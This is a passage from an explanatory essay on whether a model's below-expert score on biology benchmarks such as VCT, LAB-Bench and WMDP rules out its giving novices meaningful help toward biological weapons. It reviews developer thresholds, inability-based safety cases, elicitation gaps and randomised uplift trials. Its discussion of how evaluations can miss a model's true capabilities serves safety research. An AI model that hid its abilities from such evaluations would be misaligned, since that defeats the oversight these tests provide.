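# Does failing a test of expert-level skill show that an AI cannot give meaningful help to a novice?

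## What expert tests measure and what helping a novice means

Before they release a new large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, some developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Biological weapons get much of the attention. In one common kind of test, the model answers very hard questions and its score is compared with those of trained virologists or molecular biologists. If the model scores below those specialists, is its developer right to conclude that it cannot give a beginner meaningful help towards a weapon?

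Concluding that a model cannot give meaningful help because it failed a test is a rule-out inference, which uses a poor result to exclude a danger. This matters to developers in practice because they choose safeguards partly based on which dangers their tests can exclude. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025. Those companies' tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

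### A model's score and a person's gain

An expert-level test yields a model-alone score, which the model gets with no person involved, and an expert baseline, which human specialists get on the same questions under stated conditions. The baseline depends on those conditions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. Beginners in the same study had up to an hour and a half. The model's score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, extra training and effort that evaluators put in to bring out its best performance.

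Uplift is how much better people do with the model than a control group does without it, usually with ordinary internet search. Zhang and colleagues had ten people from outside the sciences alternate between the two conditions on written questions, and assigned 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds to one condition each for longer coding tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made the comparison in a laboratory. They randomised 153 people, 77 to language models plus the internet and 76 to the internet alone, and followed them through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Both teams took care to keep AI away from the control group, including the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results.

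A model's score on an expert-level test can be a poor guide to how much it helps beginners, as an invented example shows. Specialists average 40 on a test of 100 questions, and a model scores 30, so it fails. Beginners score 5 with only the internet and 25 with the model, a large gain even though the model is worse than a specialist. A better model scores 60 on the same test, beating the specialists, but it barely helps beginners who have to keep a dish of cells alive for a few weeks. Ten in a hundred succeed with only the internet, and eleven in a hundred succeed with the model. Most of the others spoil the cells through clumsy handling or cannot tell which of the model's suggestions to trust.

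If M is the model's score alone, E the expert baseline, A the score of novices with the model and C the score of the control group, then failing the test means M < E, and uplift is A − C. The two expressions share no term, so a failed test implies nothing about uplift without an assumption about how a person's score depends on the model's. One natural assumption is that novices do no better than the model they are using (A ≤ M), but even that only caps uplift at M − C, which is 25 points out of 100 in the invented case. Most of the dispute over the rule-out inference is about which assumption to add.

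The size of an uplift also depends on how researchers express it. Going from 5% to 25% correct is a gain of 20 percentage points, a fivefold increase, and an odds ratio of about 6.3 (the odds of a right answer go from 5 to 95 up to 25 to 75). Zhang and colleagues give their headline result as an odds ratio, whereas Hong and colleagues mostly report ratios of success rates, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

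### The main biology tests

Three public tests recur in developers' safety reports, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. They are the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), parts of LAB-Bench, and parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). A low score would mean quite different things on these tests.

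VCT, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests troubleshooting. The model gets a description of a virology experiment, often with a picture, and has to work out which factors matter. The test's writers aimed for practical questions whose answers nobody could find online. They report, as quoted by Ho and Berg, that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions within their own specialities.

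That looks surprisingly low for people answering questions about their own field, probably in part because of the scoring. In the format Zhang and colleagues describe, each question has four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone with an independent 75% chance of judging each statement correctly would get full marks on about 24% of five-statement questions. So an answer that scores zero on VCT may be mostly right, and a model below the expert baseline may still give much sound advice. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes it would take to correct each answer, which gives credit for near misses.

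LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, uses multiple-choice questions to test the everyday work of a biology researcher. FutureHouse did not design it to measure dangerous abilities, but two of its parts are especially relevant here. ProtocolQA gives the model published laboratory protocols with errors introduced and has it find them. Cloning Scenarios poses problems from real projects in molecular cloning, the assembly of pieces of DNA, and requires an understanding of how to plan, carry out and interpret such experiments. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble the ones people make, and they note that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. The successor test, *LABBench2* (2026), addresses some of these concerns. Experts now plant only errors that would unambiguously ruin the result, and some of the protocols are unpublished. The cloning tasks have changed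 more, and now require the model to produce a complete design, which software checks from end to end.

WMDP relies most on book knowledge of all the tests. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so blind guessing would score about 25%. Its 1,273 biology questions cover knowledge close to dangerous knowledge, because the team removed anything too sensitive to publish. A low-skilled person could find some of this material through routine searches. Ho and Berg think the questions often read like a science quiz.

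Li and colleagues write that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. The first claim is a cautious form of the rule-out inference, and it is fairly reasonable for a test of textbook knowledge. It applies much less well to VCT, because a model could know nearly everything in WMDP and still do worse than virologists at diagnosing a failed experiment.

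None of these tests covers a long working conversation. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) explains that each test is designed to measure one specific ability and that VCT covers only single exchanges of one question and one answer. A beginner using a chatbot can ask again, send a photograph, or try a second model.

The older tests are also becoming saturated, meaning that models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Ho and Berg judged LAB-Bench and WMDP largely saturated by June 2025. Models could still improve on VCT, but Cai reports that even GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the median virologist on it. A leading developer that wants a test its model can fail must therefore find a harder one. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the evaluations OpenAI now uses. In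 one, the model predicts which hypotheses a set of unpublished experiments will support, and in another it invents new methods for computational biology. Research scientists do both, but it isn't obvious that a novice would need a model to do either.

### Novices, tacit knowledge and meaningful help

A novice is a person with little or no training in the field, but researchers set different limits. Zhang and colleagues mean someone with little to no experience of complex biological experiments, and the people who answered their written questions had studied subjects such as English, film, sociology and psychology. Hong and colleagues admitted anyone with no more than two weeks of hands-on laboratory work in the relevant techniques. Half of their participants came from biological fields, so many of their novices had taken biology courses but done little laboratory work. Fortune (2025), reporting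 OpenAI's warnings about its coming models, explained "novice uplift" as help to people with limited scientific knowledge, which is a looser definition than either study's.

The choice of novice can raise or lower the measured benefit of a model. A biology student is likely to score higher without the model and so has less to gain from it, but is also better able to ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. A finding about film graduates may therefore not hold for biology students, and vice versa.

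Much of what separates a novice from a specialist is tacit knowledge, know-how that people seldom write down. Some of it is judgement, such as recognising the likely cause when an experiment fails, which VCT is designed to test in writing. Some is physical and perceptual skill, such as keeping a culture free of contamination or seeing at a glance that cells are unhealthy. Ho and Berg call this second kind somatic tacit knowledge and note that multiple-choice questions generally do not test it. They add that sceptics may overstate its importance, because expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles to making a weapon.

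Meaningful help is uplift large enough to matter for the harm in question. There is no consensus on how large that is, as Hong and colleagues note. When a developer publishes a threshold, it can be hard to interpret. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet, which was 25%. As Ho and Berg observe, that puts the threshold at 125%, which makes sense only if the scale runs past 100, and Anthropic did not specify the scale.

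### How developers word their thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a threshold that concerns people with modest training or means, and OpenAI and Anthropic also have a higher threshold for more expert or more novel work.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is defined as "anyone with a basic relevant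 technical background", so some of the film and English graduates in the trial by Zhang and colleagues would be too untrained to count as novices. In biology, a model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

A "counterfactual" comparison needs a baseline, and OpenAI chose the tools available in 2021. Control groups in the recent trials had the internet of 2025. If that internet, even without AI, is more useful than the 2021 tools, the trials will somewhat understate help as OpenAI defines it.

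The wording may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework. But OpenAI was still applying the existing levels to a new model in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026.

Anthropic used to tie its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For chemical and biological weapons, the company now uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 still concerns people with basic technical training and is limited to known kinds of weapon, while CB-2 concerns novel weapons and more capable groups. Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources instead of their training. The first CBRN level in the September 2025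 version of its Frontier Safety Framework concerns uplift to actors with low to medium resources.

The comparison with specialists fits the upper thresholds better than the lower ones. A model's failure to match a virologist at troubleshooting is some evidence about how much it could add to a virologist's own work, which is roughly the concern behind Critical and CB-2. High and CB-1 concern people who start with far less skill than a virologist, and expert baselines don't measure their starting skill.

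## The case that a failed test shows limited risk

People who think a failed test rules out meaningful help to novices cite novices' lack of skill as a reason. Someone who can do little alone needs a lot of help from the model, so a model that can't match specialists seems unlikely to help a novice enough to do the same work.

Righetti (2024), in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, described the reasoning from the viewpoint of an AI company's chief executive. Models already know a lot of biology, so the company uses a harder test, in which experts describe a laboratory protocol that went wrong and the model has to work out why. Models in 2024 did much worse at this than PhD-level researchers, so the chief executive is reassured and releases the model. "If an AI fails, it's probably safe", Righetti wrote, but a pass leaves the danger unclear, because a layperson might not know what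 to ask or might be unable to act on the answer. He saw this as a problem because companies could keep making harder tests without ever agreeing on a result that would justify expensive precautions.

Li and colleagues reasoned in the same way about WMDP, arguing that a model without a necessary ability can't help, but that a model that has it may still lack others. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes a pass that was largely inconclusive. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, gave the model 120 biology prompts and had three experts score each reply. The firm concluded that the model had an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to reach Amazon's threshold. By the same reasoning, the model would have fallen below the threshold if it had lacked that ability.

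Ho and Berg similarly call poor scores on biology benchmarks "a good sign" that a model adds minimal risk, and consider good scores highly ambiguous. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* (2026) accepts failed tests as "rule-out evidence", provided evaluators properly elicited the model's abilities. These writers think a failed test can increase confidence that a model is safe, but none of them thinks it proves this.

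### Four arguments for the inference

Beginners need help with more of the work than experts do. A virologist with a failed experiment may want only a diagnosis. A beginner also needs someone to plan the work, explain each technique, notice when something has gone wrong and suggest what to ask next. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small trial of ChatGPT o1, accordingly counts AI help as real uplift only if it raises an untrained person's practical skill until they can competently perform a complex technical task.

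In one respect, an expert test is easier for a model than helping a beginner. In a Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) question, a virologist has already spotted the problem, chosen the relevant details and described them in the right terms. A beginner might report only that the cells look odd. If the model can't diagnose the fault from the virologist's description, it will probably do no better with the beginner's. But this assumes that the beginner's problems will be as hard as those in the test. If most are elementary, a model can fail the test and still solve them.

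Beginners are also bad at catching the model's mistakes. The experts who scored Nova Premier gave its direct answers an average of 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. A beginner may not notice the gaps, many of which an experienced biologist would fill from memory.

Errors also build up over a long procedure. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps, the model's advice on each step is right 80% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. A beginner who follows all the advice succeeds about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). An expert who catches nine in ten of the model's mistakes follows bad advice on 2% of the steps and succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

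One defence of VCT's strict scoring is that a beginner may well act on the one false statement in an otherwise correct answer. This argument is weaker when the beginner can see that a step has failed and can repeat it or consult another model, because the advice then doesn't need to be right the first time.

Another argument for the rule-out inference is that if experts always benefit from a model before novices do, a model that is no use to experts is no use to novices either. Many people who worry about AI and biological weapons expect experts to get dangerous help first, because experts know what to ask, can tell good answers from bad, and may be stuck at only one or two points. These people see that order as a reason for caution, since developers who wait until trials show novices succeeding may miss the moment when a model becomes dangerous in more skilled hands. That risk is plausible,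 as people with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo.

There is a little evidence that AI helps experts more than novices. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an evaluation of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called the uplift mild at most and too small to be conclusive, so the difference between the groups is only weak evidence.

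Even if the ordering is right, the argument depends on two more assumptions. One is that a model that scores below experts can't help them, although people often get useful ideas from less skilled colleagues. The other is that experts and novices benefit from the same things, but a clear explanation of basic technique might help a beginner a lot even though it is worth nothing to a virologist. So the ordering is more convincing as a claim about who will first be able to make a weapon than about who gains most from the model.

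Finally, a project that needs several steps fails if any one of them fails. Let p₁, p₂, … pₙ be a person's chances of completing each step, given that the earlier ones went well. The chance of finishing is their product, which can't be larger than the smallest of them:

P(finish) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

If a beginner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing the hardest step and the model can't improve it, then even with perfect help on every other step, the beginner's overall chance of success is at most one in a thousand. To show that the risk is limited, a developer would then need to find only one indispensable step where the model is no help.

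*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), an overview of developers' results, reports a pattern that fits this argument. Models help a great deal with gathering information and substantially with design, but their uplift across the whole chain of steps is low and uncertain.

Sceptics also stress access to equipment. Ho and Berg cite virologists who say that developing a synthetic virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. But a written test doesn't measure access to a laboratory, so this obstacle limits the risk equally whether a model passes or fails. A failed test suggests limited risk only if beginners need the skill it measures, such as troubleshooting, and can't manage it on their own.

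### The inability argument in safety cases

Safety researchers have turned this kind of reasoning into a formal argument that developers can present before a release, as part of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write safety cases. The developer has the burden of proof, because reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

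*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes inability arguments, in which a developer claims that its model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if everyone had unrestricted access to it. The paper compares an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is like pointing out that the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, while other safety arguments are like saying that the robber is in jail, that the robber doesn't steal, or that the head of security says the diamond is safe.

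To support that claim, the developer lists ways of using the model to cause harm, picks a safe substitute for each (a "proxy task"), and shows that the model fails at the substitutes. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked out this argument in detail for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*.

| Step | In the cyber template | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harmful task | The model lifts a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure | The developer has found the easiest routes to serious harm |
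| Choose a substitute | Capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver looks for a string of text hidden in a practice system | The exercises are no harder than the real task and predict success at it |
| Show that the model fails | Scores stay below the apprentice's level, whether the model works alone or with a person | The evaluators brought out the model's full ability |
| Conclude | The model adds no unacceptable risk by this route | The result still holds as users find better prompts and tools |

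The choice of substitute matters most here, because a model that fails at something harder than the real task may still manage the real task. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by suggesting an easy substitute. To test whether a chatbot could give a terrorist detailed instructions, for example, they suggest asking it questions about bioweapon development, which they say could be basic. A model that can't answer basic questions almost certainly can't guide a beginner through the whole job. An expert-level test is much harder, so a developer who relies on one has to show that helping a novice is harder still. The four arguments above are the main reasons to think it is.

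Goemans and colleagues also set the comparison at a much lower skill level than an expert test does. They want evaluators to measure how non-experts and apprentices perform with only internet search, then show that the model can't raise non-experts to the apprentices' level. A model that beats apprentices but loses to specialists would fail an expert-level test, yet its developer couldn't use that failure to complete the template. The template therefore supports ruling out meaningful help to novices when a model fails a test set just above their level, but gives much less support when the test is set at the level of a trained specialist.

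It also matters how badly the model fails. Clymer and colleagues want a wide margin of safety because users may get more out of a model after its release than the evaluators did before it. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues leave room for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for extra training with over a tenth of the computing power used in the model's initial training. A model that scored only a few points below the expert baseline would leave little room for such gains. A wide margin is especially important because, as SecureBio notes, wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly flagging a safe one.

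Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working as models improve. They argue that a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities that developers test for.

### The practical argument

Developers also like tests because they can run them before a release, which may be only days or weeks after training ends. They can repeat the same test on every new model and compare the results with those of other companies. SecureBio puts the cost of creating a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on a new model costs a fraction of that. Some benchmarks cost much more to create. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the figure for LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. METR also notes that a test valued for showing that models don't beat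 experts loses much of that value once they do, which now often happens within months.

Test results can be enough to persuade outside reviewers. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), METR judged that the model did not reach Amazon's threshold for automating AI research. METR relied mainly on test scores and transcripts that Amazon had shared. Amazon also supplied information that helped METR rule out that the evaluators had badly underestimated the model. That case concerned AI research, and a developer might have more trouble finding convincing substitutes for laboratory work.

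The most capable models now pass most biology tests, so their developers have few failures to rely on. METR writes that until recently, companies could point to below-expert scores to help rule out risk. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it said it could no longer clearly rule out the risks behind its ASL-3 threshold, which it had done for every previous model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* lists later releases for which ruling out even the higher threshold, CB-2, had become "less clear".

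Developers of less capable models can still cite test results as evidence of limited risk. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a coding model from Meta that anyone can download. Meta ran biology and chemistry tests, including VCT and parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP, and concluded that open release was unlikely to add to the risk of a chemical or biological catastrophe. It acknowledged that the tests did not cover every ability that could matter in real use. Developers who release models openly need to be especially careful with this argument, because they can't recall the copies if someone later gets better performance from the model than the tests showed.

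## The case that a failed test shows little

Critics of the rule-out inference also start from novices' lack of skill, but they argue that someone who knows very little can learn a lot from a helper who is well short of expert. For example, a medical student who would fail a surgeon's exam could still teach beginners first aid.

This is more worrying because so many people use chatbots. In *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) compare the few hundred virologists from top programmes with the hundreds of millions of people who could get similar skills from language models. They conclude that such models raise biological risk by orders of magnitude. That assumes a model can give its users a virologist's skills, which is much of what is in dispute. But even a far smaller gain in skill could matter if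 a few of those many users wanted to do harm.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, cites a 2023 demonstration in which students with no biology background used chatbots to gather sensitive information about potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots of 2023 were much weaker than today's.

The best reply is that, to give meaningful help, an AI must add to what a novice could find on the internet, not just to what the novice already knows. The students might have found much of the same material with a search engine. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also reports a US national commission on biotechnology's conclusion that, as of late 2024, models did not meaningfully add to the risk from existing sources. This reply has weakened as models have improved, and Zhang and colleagues have since measured large gains over the internet alone, at least on written questions.

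Sceptics also want to judge a model's help over a whole project, as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) recommends, and not just by what it knows about biology. That is a reason to be careful with low scores as well as high ones, because a model might fail a biology test and still help with another part of the project.

### Tests harder than the job

Many expert tests measure skills that a harmful project may not need. Someone copying a known method might have little use for the research skills tested by LAB-Bench or OpenAI's newer evaluations.

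Even VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, may be harder than it needs to be. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, many of its 322 questions came from niche problems the contributing virologists had met in their own work. The answer format also adds difficulty. Ho and Berg note that models do worse when they have to select every true statement than when they answer in their own words, as they normally would for a beginner.

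Defenders of the inference can answer that niche problems are where a beginner would get stuck. Any long laboratory project is likely to run into some, and a person working in secret can't ask a colleague or a supplier for advice. This is plausible, but how much a failed test shows then depends on how often such problems come up and whether the beginner could get round them by starting again.

Hendrycks and Hiscott make the related complaint that companies are beginning to set thresholds so high that real virologists might be "not concerning enough", because they score below the leading models. According to Ho and Berg, OpenAI's o3 had the best VCT score in June 2025, at 43.8%, about twice the virologists' average. A company that set its threshold at that score would class the average virologist as harmless, although virologists have enough skill to do serious damage.

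A developer could reply that a virologist also has practical skills, access to a laboratory and years of experience that no written test covers. A model might therefore have to outscore virologists on a written test before it could help a beginner as much as a virologist working beside them. This is a fair point, but a developer who relies on it should say how much higher the model would have to score, and why.

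*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argues that developers in 2025 often did not explain how their test results supported their conclusions about risk. OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3, and the model matched or clearly beat the expert baseline on three. The company said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but did not explain why they were still below that level or what result would have changed its mind. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or safe even if it was stronger.

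### What a person can add

A test may record only a model's first answer to each problem. A person using the model can divide the problem into parts, look up anything that seems doubtful and try again when something goes wrong. Suppose the model's advice on some step works 30% of the time, so the model would do badly on a test of that step. If the user can tell whether the advice has worked, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is about 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

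Repeated attempts help much only if the model's errors vary and the user can recognise success. A model that misunderstands a technique may give the same bad advice every time. Recognising success is often easy in programming, where the user can run the code, but a mistake in biology may stay hidden for weeks and use up scarce materials.

Dividing up a problem also takes skill, and a beginner who could list the right smaller questions would already know a good deal about the subject. The beginner could ask the model for the list, but evaluators can do that too. Evaluators can also have the model plan its work, give it search and software tools, and count the best of several attempts. If the model still fails, it is less clear what a beginner would add beyond observations and physical work. Beginners in the trial by Zhang and colleagues often scored lower than the models did alone, which suggests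 that a person can also make the results worse. The argument is therefore strong against a test that allows one quick answer, but considerably weaker against a thorough one.

### A floor without a ceiling

Some critics think no test of this kind could rule out a dangerous ability, however well its designers chose the questions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that test results can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one, because when a model fails a task, the evaluators may not have found the right way to use it.

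Leaving luck aside, the score evaluators get from a model can't exceed the best score anyone could get from it. A high score therefore guarantees that the best possible score is high, but a low score leaves open how much higher the best possible score is. To conclude that the model lacks an ability, a developer also needs a limit on the gap between the two. Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say there is no principled way to find one. They cite a case where better supporting software raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting one kind of software flaw from 5% to 71%.

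Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that a model's failure on several separate skills shows that it is safe. Language models can learn from material in the conversation, such as a manual or worked examples. Barnett and Thiergart think a model that narrowly fails at every part of a dangerous task could plausibly reach the required level with such material.

The same paper contains the best reply to this objection. When the danger is human misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people can get out of the model. Evaluators who are better than novices at using the model should get at least as much out of it as any novice could, so their score is an upper limit on what novices could achieve with it, at least for the tasks they tested. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs with few resources, though perhaps not a nation state's specialists. Evaluators may also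 have advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training. The objection is therefore weaker for novices than for almost any other group.

Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important routes to harm or fail to bring out a model's full ability. If a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, or someone steals it, attackers can use nearly all the methods that evaluators can. Novices can also copy prompts and tools from more skilled people instead of inventing their own. U may therefore rise after release even if novices learn nothing about AI.

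A failed test is still evidence about a model's ability, even if it doesn't set a strict upper limit. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), for example, is an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision that its model fell short of the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one design task had received two to ten times the resources given to the model, and worried that the model could have done better. They still agreed that it probably did not reach the threshold. That judgement was about expert teams, however, and Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons.

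### Helping as a skill of its own

Expert tests mostly check whether a model gets the right answer. They give no credit for explaining the answer in terms a beginner can follow, planning the next week's work or encouraging someone who is about to give up. Research on teaching suggests that expertise and skill at helping beginners are partly separate.

Experts can misjudge what beginners find hard. In *Expert Blind Spot* (2001), Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali used evidence from mathematics and language teaching to argue that advanced knowledge can give people mistaken ideas about how students learn. A later study of 48 trainee teachers, *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* (2003), found that trainees with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to believe that pupils must master equations before they can solve algebra story problems. Pupils' actual performance did not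 fit that belief.

In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) ran four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and then estimated how many novices would know the answers. Their own knowledge consistently distorted their estimates. The virologists who help write safety tests could likewise misjudge which steps would stop a beginner.

Good performers don't necessarily give good advice. In *Tips From the Top*, a series of studies led by David Levari of Harvard Business School with 8,693 participants, people played a game after reading advice from earlier players. *Top performers don't always provide the best advice* (Young, 2022) describes one version, in which players had 60 seconds to find words in a grid of letters. Advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others, but readers rated it more highly, apparently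 because it contained more suggestions. Chatbots can produce many suggestions, so a user's feeling that a chatbot helped is weak evidence that it did.

A word game is very different from laboratory work, and Young points out that players might have gained more from the longer advice with more time to absorb it. Studies of schools are somewhat closer to the question. Asquith and colleagues note that early researchers counted teachers' mathematics courses and degrees and found no clear relationship with pupils' achievement. Later studies measured what teachers knew about particular questions. *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning* (2013), by Philip Sadler and colleagues, followed 181 physical science teachers and 9,556 of their pupils. On questions with one very popular wrong answer, pupils gained much more if their teacher could identify that answer than if the teacher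 knew only the correct one. Chen, Sonnert and colleagues found a similar pattern in biology in *The impact of high school life science teachers' subject matter knowledge* (2020).

These studies also support a reply to this argument, because they found that subject knowledge did help. Pupils in the study by Chen and colleagues were more likely to get a question right if their teacher could answer it. Where pupils had no common misconception, Sadler and colleagues found that teachers' subject knowledge alone accounted for larger gains. Most of the teachers in Sadler's study knew their subject well, according to the Harvard Gazette (2013). The research therefore gives better support for the idea that extra expertise matters less once a helper knows the lesson than for the idea that people can teach what they get wrong. If a model fails VCT, a developer can't tell from its score relative to virologists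 whether it is like a teacher without a doctorate or like one who hasn't read the textbook.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) want tests to cover more of what guiding a project involves. They warn that inadequate benchmarks and too much reliance on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create "a false sense of security". They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus and judged the guidance accurate. Neither example settles how much a typical novice would gain, because one successful attacker doesn't show how many others tried and gave up, and a beginner may still find accurate guidance too hard to carry out.

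### When failure does count

People who hold this view can still accept some failures as evidence of safety, especially on basic questions such as those Clymer and colleagues suggest. A model that lacks basic knowledge can't make up for it with patient explanation, and poor elicitation is a less convincing explanation for the failure, since getting a model to answer a simple question takes little skill. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves accepted in April 2025 that no freely available model could create and release a lethal virus on its own for a user with no expertise, although they thought models were already adding to the risk.

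The test has to be relevant as well as easy. A model that can't work out the length of a piece of DNA may still be able to explain how to keep cells alive. And leading models rarely fail easy tests any more. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts.

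## The case for testing people instead of models

Both views so far infer how much a model would help a novice from what the model can do alone. On a third view, a model's passing or failing a test is weak evidence of how much it would help novices, so researchers should give the model to some novices, withhold it from others and compare how the two groups do.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* comes close to this view. It compares four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. The first, the 2023 student demonstration, had no control group. The paper calls for trials with clear controls and realistic conditions, and warns governments against requiring assessments that lack them.

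Righetti described a trial that he thought would change minds. Researchers would give each non-expert $50,000, perhaps three months and a secure laboratory set up like one in a garage. Everyone would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. They would have to find a method, buy equipment and learn the manual skills on their own, and anyone who succeeded would receive a large payment. An expert could supervise and step in to prevent harm.

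Righetti could imagine experts and decision-makers agreeing that an AI that passed this trial was very dangerous. But he left open what would count as passing, and asked whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough, or 50%. If most people in both groups succeeded, that would also be bad news about biological weapons, but restricting the AI would do little to reduce the danger.

### How an uplift trial works

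Recruitment determines whose uplift a trial measures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Amazon that invited over 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants. Those assigned to biology had completed at least one relevant college course but had no biology degree. Few teams can be this selective. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who had run uplift trials, most of whom recruited whoever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct contact.

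The researchers then decide at random who gets the model. If people could choose, the most enthusiastic AI users might all pick it, and they might also be better at research.

Keeping AI away from the control group is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting biological and chemical evaluations, warns that participants may use a chatbot at home after a session or swap tips with people in the other group. Either would raise the control group's score and make the uplift look smaller. The uplift would also look smaller if people in the model group ignored the model, as a few did in OpenAI's trial of GPT-4.

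Researchers also need an outcome to measure, such as success at a laboratory task or an expert's grade for a written plan. Gupta and colleagues used written plans, and their graders didn't know which participants had used the model. The researchers decided in advance to call uplift "material" only if the gain was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used it to improve an existing one. No one carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would work.

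Finally, the trial needs enough people. Its statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Take A and C again as the success rates with and without the model. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [A(1 − A) + C(1 − C)] / (A − C)²

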